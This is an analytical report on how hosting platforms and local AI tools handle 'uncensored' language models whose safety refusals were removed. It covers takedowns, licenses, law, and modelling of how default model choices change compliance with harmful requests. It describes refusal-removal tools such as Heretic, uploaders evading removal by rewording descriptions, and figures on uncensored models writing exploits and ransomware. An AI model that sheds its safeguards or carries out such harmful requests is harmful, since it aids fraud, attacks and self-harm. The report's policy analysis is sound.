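Hugging Face has the most detailed rules. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, dates the current text to 10 April 2025 and had recorded no change by October 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). The policy bans illegal content and all sexual material involving minors. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code.

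None of these categories covers a model merely because it seldom refuses. In July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The last tag comes from Heretic, Weidmann's program for removing refusals. The word "designed" is important because a model without refusals can be used for a phishing email, a crime novel or a security test, so the uploader's own description may be the best evidence of what the model is for. An uploader who deletes the word "offensive" from the description can offer the same weights with less risk of removal.

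Hugging Face's community policy is better suited to images and voices than to text. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which presented the June 2023 revision, named consent as the core value, both for what users see and for how people are represented. That principle clearly applies to a fake nude of a real person, but it hardly helps in judging a language model that explains how to pick a lock, since nobody's consent is missing.

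Hugging Face could restrict uncensored models without changing its rules. A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* lets the company moderate other types of content as machine learning advances. Another clause, which ConductAtlas labels as applying to Australian users, requires uploaders to minimize the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. An uploader who removes a model's refusals and adds no other safeguard would have trouble showing that they met this requirement.

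Ollama's rules are much shorter. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated in March, require users to be at least 18, obey the law and not transmit "harmful, offensive, or illegal content". Ollama evidently doesn't read "offensive" strictly, because it hosts llama2-uncensored in its official library, and a strict reading would cover much of what people want from an uncensored model. The terms don't mention uncensored models or require a warning label. Ollama can suspend an account for any reason if it gives notice.

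LM Studio has one set of terms for its desktop app and another, the *Hub Cloud Services Terms and Conditions* (2026), for its online services. Both matter less for uncensored models than how the app finds models. It searches Hugging Face, so that site's rules largely determine what an LM Studio user can find.

GitHub blocks files larger than 100 megabytes in ordinary repositories, so people use it for programs, such as Heretic, rather than weights. The applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub included nine dedicated malware generators. Under one of its stricter rules, GitHub may remove extremist material even if it has a research or journalistic context. That rule covers material in a repository, and it would not obviously apply to a program just because someone could write propaganda with it.

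### Permission and promotion

The three companies that distribute models differ more in what they promote than in what they permit.

| | Hugging Face | Ollama | LM Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Thousands of uncensored models | About a dozen in the official library, more on personal accounts | Relies mostly on Hugging Face |
| Searching | Finds them by name or tag | Finds them by name | Shows Hugging Face's results |
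| Ranking | Any model can trend | Library ordered by pulls | Ranks its own catalog |
| Featuring | No known staff list of them | One in an older quickstart | None labeled uncensored |

Hugging Face shows everyone the same public content, without personalized recommendations. According to the policy text quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), the number of likes in the past few days influences what trends. An uncensored model can therefore reach the trending page without anyone at the company choosing it, and likes from a few hundred enthusiasts may be enough to show it to people who were looking for something else.

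Hugging Face can also change how content is ranked. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) lists "Unranking the Content" as a measure separate from removal. In principle, Hugging Face could keep every uncensored model available but leave them all out of its trending list, though it has not announced such a policy.

Hugging Face and Ollama both have rules that, on paper, protect their rankings from manipulation. Hugging Face's policy covers manipulation of the site's metrics, as ConductAtlas notes. Ollama's terms forbid automated access without permission. In early 2026, a program apparently pulled most of Ollama's library, which would have broken that rule unless Ollama allowed it or ran the program itself. Either way, Ollama left the extra pulls in the counts that order its library page.

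Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would remain open and support open-weight models "from every model builder". That wording is broad enough to include people who remove refusals from models, but the promise is general and doesn't bind Nvidia to keep any particular kind of model.

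### Gates and labels

Hugging Face lets uploaders gate a model, so that users must accept conditions before downloading its files. Uploaders of uncensored models use gates too. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found one on a version of GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Such a gate records who accepted which conditions, but it doesn't check whether they intend to follow them.

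A gate also applies only to downloads from the page it is on. Meta requires people to accept its license before they download Llama from its own Hugging Face page, but Ollama users can get Llama 3.2 with a single command and no form. Many repackaged copies can also be downloaded without a form. So people who go to the original developer are the most likely to see a gate, while beginners who rely on a local tool usually bypass it without knowing.

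Labels have a similar weakness, because someone who pastes a model's address into Ollama can download it without opening the page where the warning appears. Hugging Face has a "not for all audiences" tag, which ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging* describes as a way of gating models unsuitable for a general audience. The tag warns visitors about a model's content but doesn't measure how often the model refuses.

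In Ollama's library, the only warning on an uncensored model is usually the word "uncensored" in its name or description, and Dolphin 3 doesn't have that. A factual label, such as the share of a standard set of unsafe requests that the model carries out, would be more useful to newcomers, but none of the three companies requires one.

### Reports and removals

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describing the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion on the model's page, while reports about comments go to the company's moderators. Public discussion suits disputes about faulty files or missing credits much better than complaints from the subject of a deepfake, because complaining there draws attention to the model. People can also write to the company's legal address, and those who disagree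 with a decision can take it to an outside dispute body.

Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it, or suspend the account. Its known decisions appear inconsistent. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported on models for making pornographic images of celebrities, which the company's content policy clearly forbids. After Transformer sent it links to the models, Hugging Face removed some and left others up.

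The clearest case of a platform removing an uncensored language model came in early October 2026, when Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". There was reason to worry about this model in particular. The previous month, Anthropic had found that the ordinary GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that with its restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

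But Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other models marketed as "unrestricted" or "abliterated" in November, including the gated GLM-5.3. Another account's GLM-5.3 was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and kept the others. The simplest explanation is that it acts on individual complaints and doesn't search for similar models, although the October removal could have had a cause that neither side has disclosed.

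Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, web pages on its site where visitors can use a model without downloading it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined these tools in July. A summary in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress gives the main results:

- Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a clothed woman in a picture when given a six-word request.
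- Of nearly 500 Spaces, 3% showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked the user's request or picture.
- AI Forensics set up Spaces of its own, without advertising them for sexual content. Even so, 73% of the requests they received were sexual, and nearly 7% of those involved a minor.

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers but reportedly said that it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the whole site. Individual Spaces can have filters, however, since 3% of them seemed to. If Hugging Face moderates so little of what happens on its own pages, it is unlikely to be checking how people use thousands of uncensored language models at home.

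### The disappearance of Triangle104

Triangle104 was the second-largest repackager of uncensored models in 10a Labs' data, with 936 compressed copies. About 74% of its output was uncensored, a higher share than most repackagers, and it seems to have picked models by looking for words such as "uncensored" in their descriptions. The account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after 10a Labs finished collecting data in early March 2026.

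10a Labs doesn't say who removed them or why. Hugging Face may have closed the account, or the owner may have deleted it. The case doesn't prove that Hugging Face acts against repackagers, but it gives some idea of what such action could achieve.

Without Triangle104, the number of compressed copies in the data falls from 8,164 to 7,228, and the average per original model falls from 2.4 to 2.1. The number of originals stays at 3,471 because Triangle104 only converted other people's models. Someone who had bookmarked one of its files would get an error, but could often find the same model from mradermacher or ask mradermacher to convert it.

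10a Labs says that the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". That is probably true of most of the models, though 10a Labs does not say how many were still available in compressed form elsewhere. An obscure model that only Triangle104 had converted may now exist only at full size, which is enough to keep many beginners from using it.

A larger purge that also removed mradermacher and RichardErkhov would have more effect, leaving only about 3,960 compressed copies, or 1.1 per original. For this reason, 10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply of uncensored models. RichardErkhov also describes itself as part of "Team mradermacher". But closing RichardErkhov's account to remove 364 uncensored models would also remove more than 25,000 others. Conversion requires only a widely available program, so new accounts could convert the most popular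 models again within days.

### Why deleting the original leaves the copies

When an uploader deletes a repository from Hugging Face, the versions other people made from it remain, because each repository has its own files. Any copies in Ollama's registry also remain, because another company keeps them on its own servers. Neither company can delete copies on private disks. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was back on Hugging Face under another account within nine days of its removal.

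People who make uncensored models also expect removals. Weidmann told NPR in May 2026 that he was working to keep Heretic available if platforms take down altered models. As long as Heretic and the safety-tuned originals remain public, someone can recreate a deleted uncensored model without a copy of it.

A list maker who wants fewer people to use a model can delist it, which removes it from a page, ranking or set of recommendations but leaves its files in place. If Ollama dropped llama2-uncensored from its library page but kept the files, the command "ollama run llama2-uncensored" would still work. If it also deleted the files, the command would fail for new users, as would any program that installs the model automatically.

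| | Someone browsing the list | Someone who has the exact name | Someone who has the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| After delisting | Probably won't see the model | Can still download it | Notices nothing |
| After deletion of one repository | May see another copy | Gets an error and has to look for a copy | Notices nothing |

LM Studio says each release of its app includes a copy of the catalog from around the time of release, so an old installation may keep showing a delisted model for a while. Delisting a model also wouldn't remove its file from the lmstudio-community account, where Jan and Ollama users could still find it.

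### What the licenses ask

Developers of open-weight models can set conditions for altering or sharing their weights. These conditions vary greatly, even between versions of the same model family.

| Model | License | Duties when passing on an altered copy | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Meta's own | Include the license, display "Built with Llama", begin the new model's name with "Llama" | Yes |
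| Gemma 3 | Google's own | Include the terms, bind recipients to the use limits, mark changed files | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Include the license, keep existing notices, mark changed files | None |
| Qwen 3 | Apache 2.0 | Same as Gemma 4 | None |

Google adopted Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, for Gemma 4, as Willison noted on the model's release. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 are the two newest model families that beginners are likely to encounter. Anyone can remove the refusals from either and publish the result without breaking the license, provided they follow its notice requirements, so platforms have no license grounds for removing an uncensored copy that does.

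Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from deliberately removing safety measures, which would seem to rule out uncensored versions. The policy gives an email address for reporting violations and unlicensed uses, but the account huihui_ai still had its uncensored Llama 3.2 on Ollama in about April 2026.

Meta does not seem to enforce even the naming rule in Llama 3.1's license, which is far easier to check. The rule requires the name of any model built from Llama 3.1 to begin with "Llama". Dolphin 3 is built from Llama 3.1, and Ollama has listed it as "dolphin3" since about January 2025. LM Studio's catalog has included Hermes 3, another Llama adaptation with its own name. The makers of these models may have separate permission from Meta. If they don't, the names clearly breach the license, and Meta has allowed Ollama and LM Studio to list the models under them.

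List makers pass on license texts, as Ollama does with llama2-uncensored. On its page for *LFM2.5 2.6B GGUF*, a converted copy of another developer's small model, LM Studio describes how it changed the files and tells users to review the license, which limits commercial use. But there is no publicly known case of Ollama or LM Studio removing an uncensored model because its maker broke the original developer's safety terms.

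In 2023, one of Hugging Face's founders removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported. The founder said that using it for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software behind it, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. A license can thus give a platform a reason to remove a model it already wants to remove, but it hardly forces the platform to treat similar models the same way.

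Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined in 2023 published what they allowed and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules. Developers can't see private use of open weights, but anyone can see a published uncensored copy. A developer who objects to a copy could send Hugging Face or Ollama a copyright notice. On Hugging Face, the uploader can contest the notice, and the developer then has 14 business days to take legal action. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which gives developers another reason not to sue over a hobbyist's upload.

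### European law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning those who develop such a model and put it on the European market. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the very largest models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

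A person who alters a model can also become a provider. As a rough threshold, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the alteration to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the alteration.

Removing refusals takes far less computation than that threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has eight billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³, which would take a home graphics card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second about 76 years. Heretic can remove a model's refusals in minutes. Nearly everyone who uncensors a model on a home computer therefore has no duties as a provider under the Act, and even a modifier who exceeded the threshold would not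 have to restore the refusals.

List makers also fall largely outside the Act. Under the guidelines, when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository. The Act's duties for distributors apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not to ordinary chat programs. The Act does not require Ollama or LM Studio to test a model before listing it, label it as uncensored or put a safety-tuned model first.

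The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires Hugging Face to let people report illegal content, give reasons when it removes something, and explain the main factors behind its rankings. The last requirement is presumably why Hugging Face's policy mentions recent likes. Small companies are exempt from the ranking rule, and Ollama, with a staff of 14, may well qualify. In any case, the law is about illegal content, and a language model that seldom refuses is not illegal in itself.

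### Britain and the United States

Britain has no general law on AI models. Its Online Safety Act requires platforms where users share content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. Crime and Policing legislation, introduced in 2025, includes an offence for AI tools made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. The offence would not normally cover a general language model without refusals, but it would cover some image add-ons on sharing sites. Britain and the EU have also taken steps towards banning apps that undress people in photographs (Moon, 2026, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*).

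No US federal law requires anyone to keep a model's safety tuning or requires platforms to screen the models they host or list. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers the images, not any model used to make them. California's frontier AI law covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, over a hundred times as many as it took to train the small Llama.

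In late April 2026, House lawmakers attended a demonstration of abliterated models by researchers at NCITE. NCITE is a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, supported by the Department of Homeland Security. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said after the demonstration that it was frightening how readily available the software was on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people get these models and tools from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. A rule for two well-known American companies would be far easier to enforce than one for anonymous sellers.

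On 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive about AI Forensics' findings. She asked how the company reviewed hosted tools before they became public, how many it had removed, and how people could report that a tool had been used to make intimate images of them, and requested answers by 20 August. Her questions were mainly about deepfakes and hosted tools. Because the letter was only a request, it created no new legal duty for Hugging Face to change how it ranks or removes uncensored language models.

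## What a different default could change, and for whom

Ollama and LM Studio both show newcomers a safety-tuned model first, though no law or platform rule requires it. If one of them preselected an uncensored model instead, some users would never notice, some would be pleased, and some would have looked for such a model anyway.

### Three groups of users

A simple model keeps these users apart. Indifferent users want a chatbot that works and have no opinion about refusals. Annoyed users have harmless or borderline requests that their model keeps declining. Users set on harm want help with something like fraud or an attack. In each group, a share *f* keeps the default and everyone else picks another model. The group's expected compliance rate is then:

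*f* × (the default's rate) + (1 − *f*) × (the rate of the model chosen instead)

The two rates, 19.2% for safety-tuned models and 80.0% for uncensored ones, are averages from the tests in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Nobody has measured the shares, so those below are assumptions. Indifferent users who leave the default choose a safety-tuned model, and other users who leave it choose an uncensored one. If 40% of annoyed users keep a safety-tuned default and 60% switch, their average rate is 0.4 × 19.2 + 0.6 × 80.0, or 55.7%.

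| Group | Assumed share keeping the default | Compliance, safety-tuned default | Compliance, uncensored default | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 90% | 19.2% | 73.9% | 54.7 |
| Annoyed by refusals | 40% | 55.7% | 80.0% | 24.3 |
| Set on harm | 5% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 3.0 |

People who leave the default end up with the same kind of model whichever default is set, so the increase is *f* × 60.8 points, where *f* is the share of users who keep the default. The conclusion that the default matters least for users set on harm therefore depends entirely on the assumption that they seldom keep it.

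### Other shares and other rates

| Group | Low share | Assumed share | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50%: up 30.4 points | 90%: up 54.7 | 99%: up 60.2 |
| Annoyed by refusals | 20%: up 12.2 | 40%: up 24.3 | 70%: up 42.6 |
| Set on harm | 1%: up 0.6 | 5%: up 3.0 | 30%: up 18.2 |

The 90% figure for indifferent users may be too high. In experiments pooled by Jachimowicz and colleagues, presetting an option raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points, which here would mean an increase of only 16 points. But those experiments included people with firm preferences, and an uncensored default would be easy to overlook because either kind of model will do an ordinary task such as rewriting a letter.

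The compliance rates are uncertain too. Individual models in the tests typically differed from their group's average by 11 or 12 points. If both averages were off by that much, the increase for indifferent users could range from 34 to 76 points.

The choice of default also matters among safety-tuned models, because they differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five in Ollama, at 4-bit compression and with no system prompt, on requests for help with harmful acts in seven fields, including human trafficking, election manipulation and surveillance. Average compliance ranged from 16.0% for Llama 3.3 to 57.4% for Mistral Nemo. If 90% of indifferent users keep the default, replacing Llama 3.3 with Mistral Nemo would raise the compliance rate for indifferent users by 37 points, about two thirds of the increase from an uncensored default.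 The comparison with an uncensored default is rough because the two sets of tests used different requests. Llama 3.3, the largest of the five at 70 billion weights, won't run on most home computers, so a tool that needs a default for ordinary laptops may have to use a model that complies more often.

A compliance rate also leaves out how often people make unsafe requests. The next table gives invented numbers for 1,000 users in one month.

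| Group | Users | Unsafe requests | Carried out, safety-tuned default | Carried out, uncensored default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 800 | 80 | 15 | 59 |
| Annoyed by refusals | 190 | 380 | 212 | 304 |
| Set on harm | 10 | 500 | 385 | 400 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **960** | **612** | **763** |

The total rises by a quarter. Ten people account for more than half of it under either default, and most of the increase comes from annoyed users, many of whose requests look dangerous but aren't. On these numbers, a careful default would help a tool maker worried about organized crime less than one worried about people who come across harmful answers without looking for them. The gain for the first would be small, while the number for indifferent users nearly quadruples.

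### How offenders find their models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* offers a partial check on the assumption about users set on harm. Lin and colleagues began with 1,218 models labeled as uncensored and traced other models on Hugging Face that were derived from them or trained on the same data. This led to 11,598 uncensored models. They tested 84 of these, and all were uncensored. They then looked for the models on commercial websites, GitHub and three underground forums.

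Website operators seem to have chosen their models carefully. Lin and colleagues found 52 sites running uncensored models, and in 85% of the services they classed as malicious, the model's advertised abilities closely matched what the site sold. The most common model was MythoMax, which suits role-play and stories and ran on 18 sites. The Dolphin family leads among GitHub applications, but its most common version ran on six sites. Some companies trained their own models.

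Would-be fraudsters with no technical background can also get model names from the forums, without consulting a tool's list. The forums had 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Most advertised a service, but in the rest, experienced members explained how to build a private substitute for one and recommended 60 models in total.

This evidence is consistent with a low *f*, but it doesn't establish that *f* is 5%. Lin and colleagues searched for the names of uncensored models, so they could not have found anyone who wrote scam emails with the default Llama. Such people may be common. A scam email can look like any polite business letter, and a safety-tuned model will write one if the request doesn't mention the scam. Making the default safer therefore wouldn't do much to stop these offenders, even though they use it.

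The study's distinction between safety-tuned and uncensored models is also blurry. Its most downloaded "uncensored" model, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, which Mistral released without safety measures, so nobody had removed its refusals. The top ten also includes version 0.3 of Mistral's chat model, the version Ollama offers under the plain name "mistral". By the study's definition, a newcomer can get an uncensored model from a well-known company without any warning.

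Lin and colleagues counted a harmful request as answered if the response contained no stock refusal phrase, however useless the response was. In their tests, the uncensored models answered 69.3% of harmful requests and the others 23.1%. This looser definition may help explain why the gap between the two groups was smaller in their tests. With their rates, an uncensored default would raise compliance among indifferent users by 42 points instead of 55.

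### Harm without intent

People can be harmed by a model they never chose. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub built on uncensored models. They considered 14 malicious, all for sexual role-play or stories, and most of the rest benign, such as voice assistants, document readers and medical advisers. The malicious share is far below the quarter that 10a Labs reported, but two security professionals checked all 229 by hand. If the lower figure is more accurate, most people who encounter an uncensored model through such an application are using it for something ordinary.

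These users are in effect a fourth group, with *f* close to 100%, because the developer chooses the model for them. They may not be able to find out which model they are using. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play site with more than 14,000 active users, renamed its two Dolphin models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)".

Children are mostly in the same position. A child uses whatever a parent has installed or a friend has shared, which could be one of the Telegram bots that 10a Labs found. Ollama's terms require users to be at least 18, but when a parent installs the program for the whole family, only the parent has met that requirement. For a child at that computer, the parent's default is probably the only safeguard.

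A person in crisis is also unlikely to compare models before using one. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, told NPR that he worries more about the encouragement in the models' answers than the information. He described altered models with a "bubbly persona" that praised a plan to build a bomb, and imagined the effect on someone with no other social contact. The same enthusiasm could be dangerous for someone thinking about suicide. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested models on plainly harmful requests, including one for an email to manipulate somebody into self-harm. Uncensored models usually carried out these requests, while safety-tuned models almost never did.

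A safety-tuned default gives a desperate person a better chance of a careful answer, but it doesn't guarantee one. Parents have accused popular chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves, and a blunt refusal may also leave the person feeling more alone.

Businesses have a different problem, because a model's refusals on one subject don't reliably predict its refusals on another. In Bugaud's tests, the five safety-tuned models helped with 14.7% of requests about human trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. Mistral Nemo produced a surveillance design every time. Within labor abuse alone, compliance ranged from 0% for exploiting migrants to 84.4% for spying on workers. A company building a personnel tool on a preset model might try a few shocking requests, see them refused, and wrongly conclude that the model will also refuse to design an intrusive monitoring system.

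Bugaud notes that the models tended to refuse what the law clearly treats as a crime, and suspects that wording matters too. Requests phrased as engineering problems, as a business would naturally phrase them, got more help. Gemma, one of the five models tested, also judged the answers, but a second model agreed with it on about 95% of those it checked.

A preset can also cause legal trouble. Lin and colleagues found that a quarter of the open uncensored models on 52 commercial websites had licenses forbidding commercial use. Nearly half of the sites used at least one of these models.

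### Which measures reach whom

A tool maker can take several measures short of banning uncensored models. The entries in this table are judgments based on the three-group model and the evidence on defaults. Nobody has tried these measures side by side in a local AI tool.

| Measure | Indifferent users | Annoyed users | Users set on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety-tuned models first | Large effect | Some effect | Almost none |
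| Label uncensored models | Helps those who read labels | Makes the models easier to find | Makes the models easier to find |
| Move them to a separate section | Prevents most accidental installs | One extra click | One extra click |
| Bundle a guard model | Protects those who leave it on | Many would turn it off | Nearly all would turn it off |
| Delist uncensored models | Prevents most accidental installs | Sends many to Hugging Face | Costs them a few minutes |

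Reordering a default model list takes little effort and leaves every model available. Ollama and LM Studio already start newcomers on safety-tuned models, so most of the benefit has already been achieved. The remaining gains would come from moving entries that look like ordinary general-purpose models, such as Dolphin 3.

Labels would help with those entries, but only 16.5% of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified on Hugging Face had the "not for all audiences" tag. A label with a single compliance rate could also mislead. Gemma 3 complied with 44% of Bugaud's requests on average, but with 8% of those about trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance. Separate rates for three or four subjects would be less misleading, though fewer people would read them.

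Listing uncensored models in a separate section would probably affect indifferent users nearly as much as delisting the models, with less inconvenience for everyone else. But it would also gather the models in one convenient place, which might tempt curious users who would otherwise never have searched for one. This would make little difference to offenders who already have forums to advise them.

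Unlike the other measures, a guard model takes effect after someone has installed an uncensored model. Suppose a guard catches 80% of unsafe requests and 90% of indifferent users leave it on. The compliance rate for these users' unsafe requests to an uncensored model would fall from 80.0% to 22.4%, close to the rate for a safety-tuned model. If only 5% of users set on harm left the guard on, the rate for their requests would fall to 76.8%.

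Running a guard model alongside a chat model takes considerable extra storage and memory. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), the guard models Llama Guard and WildGuard have seven billion weights each, about as many as a typical local chat model. At 4 bits, those weights take up roughly another 3.5 gigabytes, more than the whole Gemma 3 file in Ollama's quickstart. The same paper proposes a smaller guard, which would need less space. Guards also make mistakes. *OneShield* (2025), which reviews such filters and presents its own, warns that overly strict ones make a conversation less fluid. Users who have just switched models to avoid refusals will not put up with a guard that blocks the new model's answers.

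Delisting also does not reach people who follow another program's instructions. Some of the sexual role-play programs that 10a Labs examined come with installation instructions to select an uncensored model in Ollama. Even deleting models from Hugging Face would leave many copies online, since a third of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* were also on at least one of five other hosting sites.

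All five measures mostly just make things harder for annoyed users. It might be better to show them a safety-tuned model that refuses less, as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 did in the tests on Swiss court judgments. If half of the annoyed users who leave a safety-tuned default chose such a model, and it also complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests, the group's compliance rate would fall from 55.7% to 37.4%. A tool could suggest the model after a refusal, when the user is most likely to be looking for an alternative.

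### The case against steering

Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, objects to safety tuning because of who controls it. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". The researchers Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann make a related argument on the *Digdeep Podcast* (2026) from MCML, a German machine-learning research center. They say the mechanisms that protect people from harmful content can also be used for censorship, and that a few AI companies and governments now control those mechanisms.

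Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* relays a report which found that AI models followed repressive countries' limits on speech even in places where those limits aren't law. A demonstrator in Brisbane, for example, might get no help with a leaflet about China or Saudi Arabia. The report could not establish whether the cause was biased training data or companies' caution about legal risks. One reader of the story asked why anyone would pay for such a model when uncensored open-weight ones are free.

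Weidmann's argument is much stronger against a ban than against a default. If a tool presets a safety-tuned model, users can still find an uncensored one with a short search, so the powerful gain no exclusive access. But if nine in ten indifferent users keep the default, whoever picks it still largely decides what those users' models will discuss. At Ollama, a company of 14 people makes that choice. Using a popularity ranking would only shift the choice to earlier users and automated downloads. The sensible response to Weidmann is for tool makers to publish their reasons for choosing a default and to avoid models that refuse political questions.

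Weidmann also compares AI to a search engine, a tool that criminals happen to use. The comparison works for looking up facts but less well for the conversations that worry Hunter, because AI can praise a user's plans in a way that a search engine doesn't.

Most users would recognize the complaint about needless refusals. Members of the forum that Lee and colleagues studied called the filters on commercial models "paternalistic" and compared a model limited for safety to a dull knife. They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, which some defended as safer than ordinary pornography. It is hard to see whom a refusal protects when an adult is writing fiction alone. This is a good reason to keep uncensored models available and easy to find, but it doesn't require showing them to everyone first. It is also a reason not to choose a default model that refuses too much.

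Some members of the same forum thought restrictions were pointless because there will always be bad actors. The three-group model largely supports this view for people set on harm, whose compliance rate hardly changes, but not for children or people in crisis, who aren't bad actors and are the least likely to change a preset. Members also feared that if trusted sites stopped offering open models, people would turn to a black market and download files from "a random torrent", which might contain malicious software. That would be a serious drawback of deleting models. If a tool only delists a model, people will go to Hugging Face, which LM Studio already searches, so downloading it will be no riskier than before.

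Security workers have the strongest practical claim, because they need models that will discuss attacks. Abliteration AI, a start-up, already makes money from models without refusals. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes these models as both a help to security teams and a new opportunity for misuse. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, is more worried about misuse. He told a conference in November that advanced capability is now available to anyone "regardless of intent", as Stokel-Walker reports. The two views conflict over whether such models should be public at all, but much less over defaults, because a professional would lose perhaps a minute opening a separate section or typing a model's full name.

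In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj suggests reducing the conflict by letting communities or individual users adjust a model's limits to their own values. A novelist could then allow violence in fiction without also getting a model that writes phishing scripts. Someone would still have to choose the defaults and decide which limits users can't change, and most indifferent users would probably keep the defaults.
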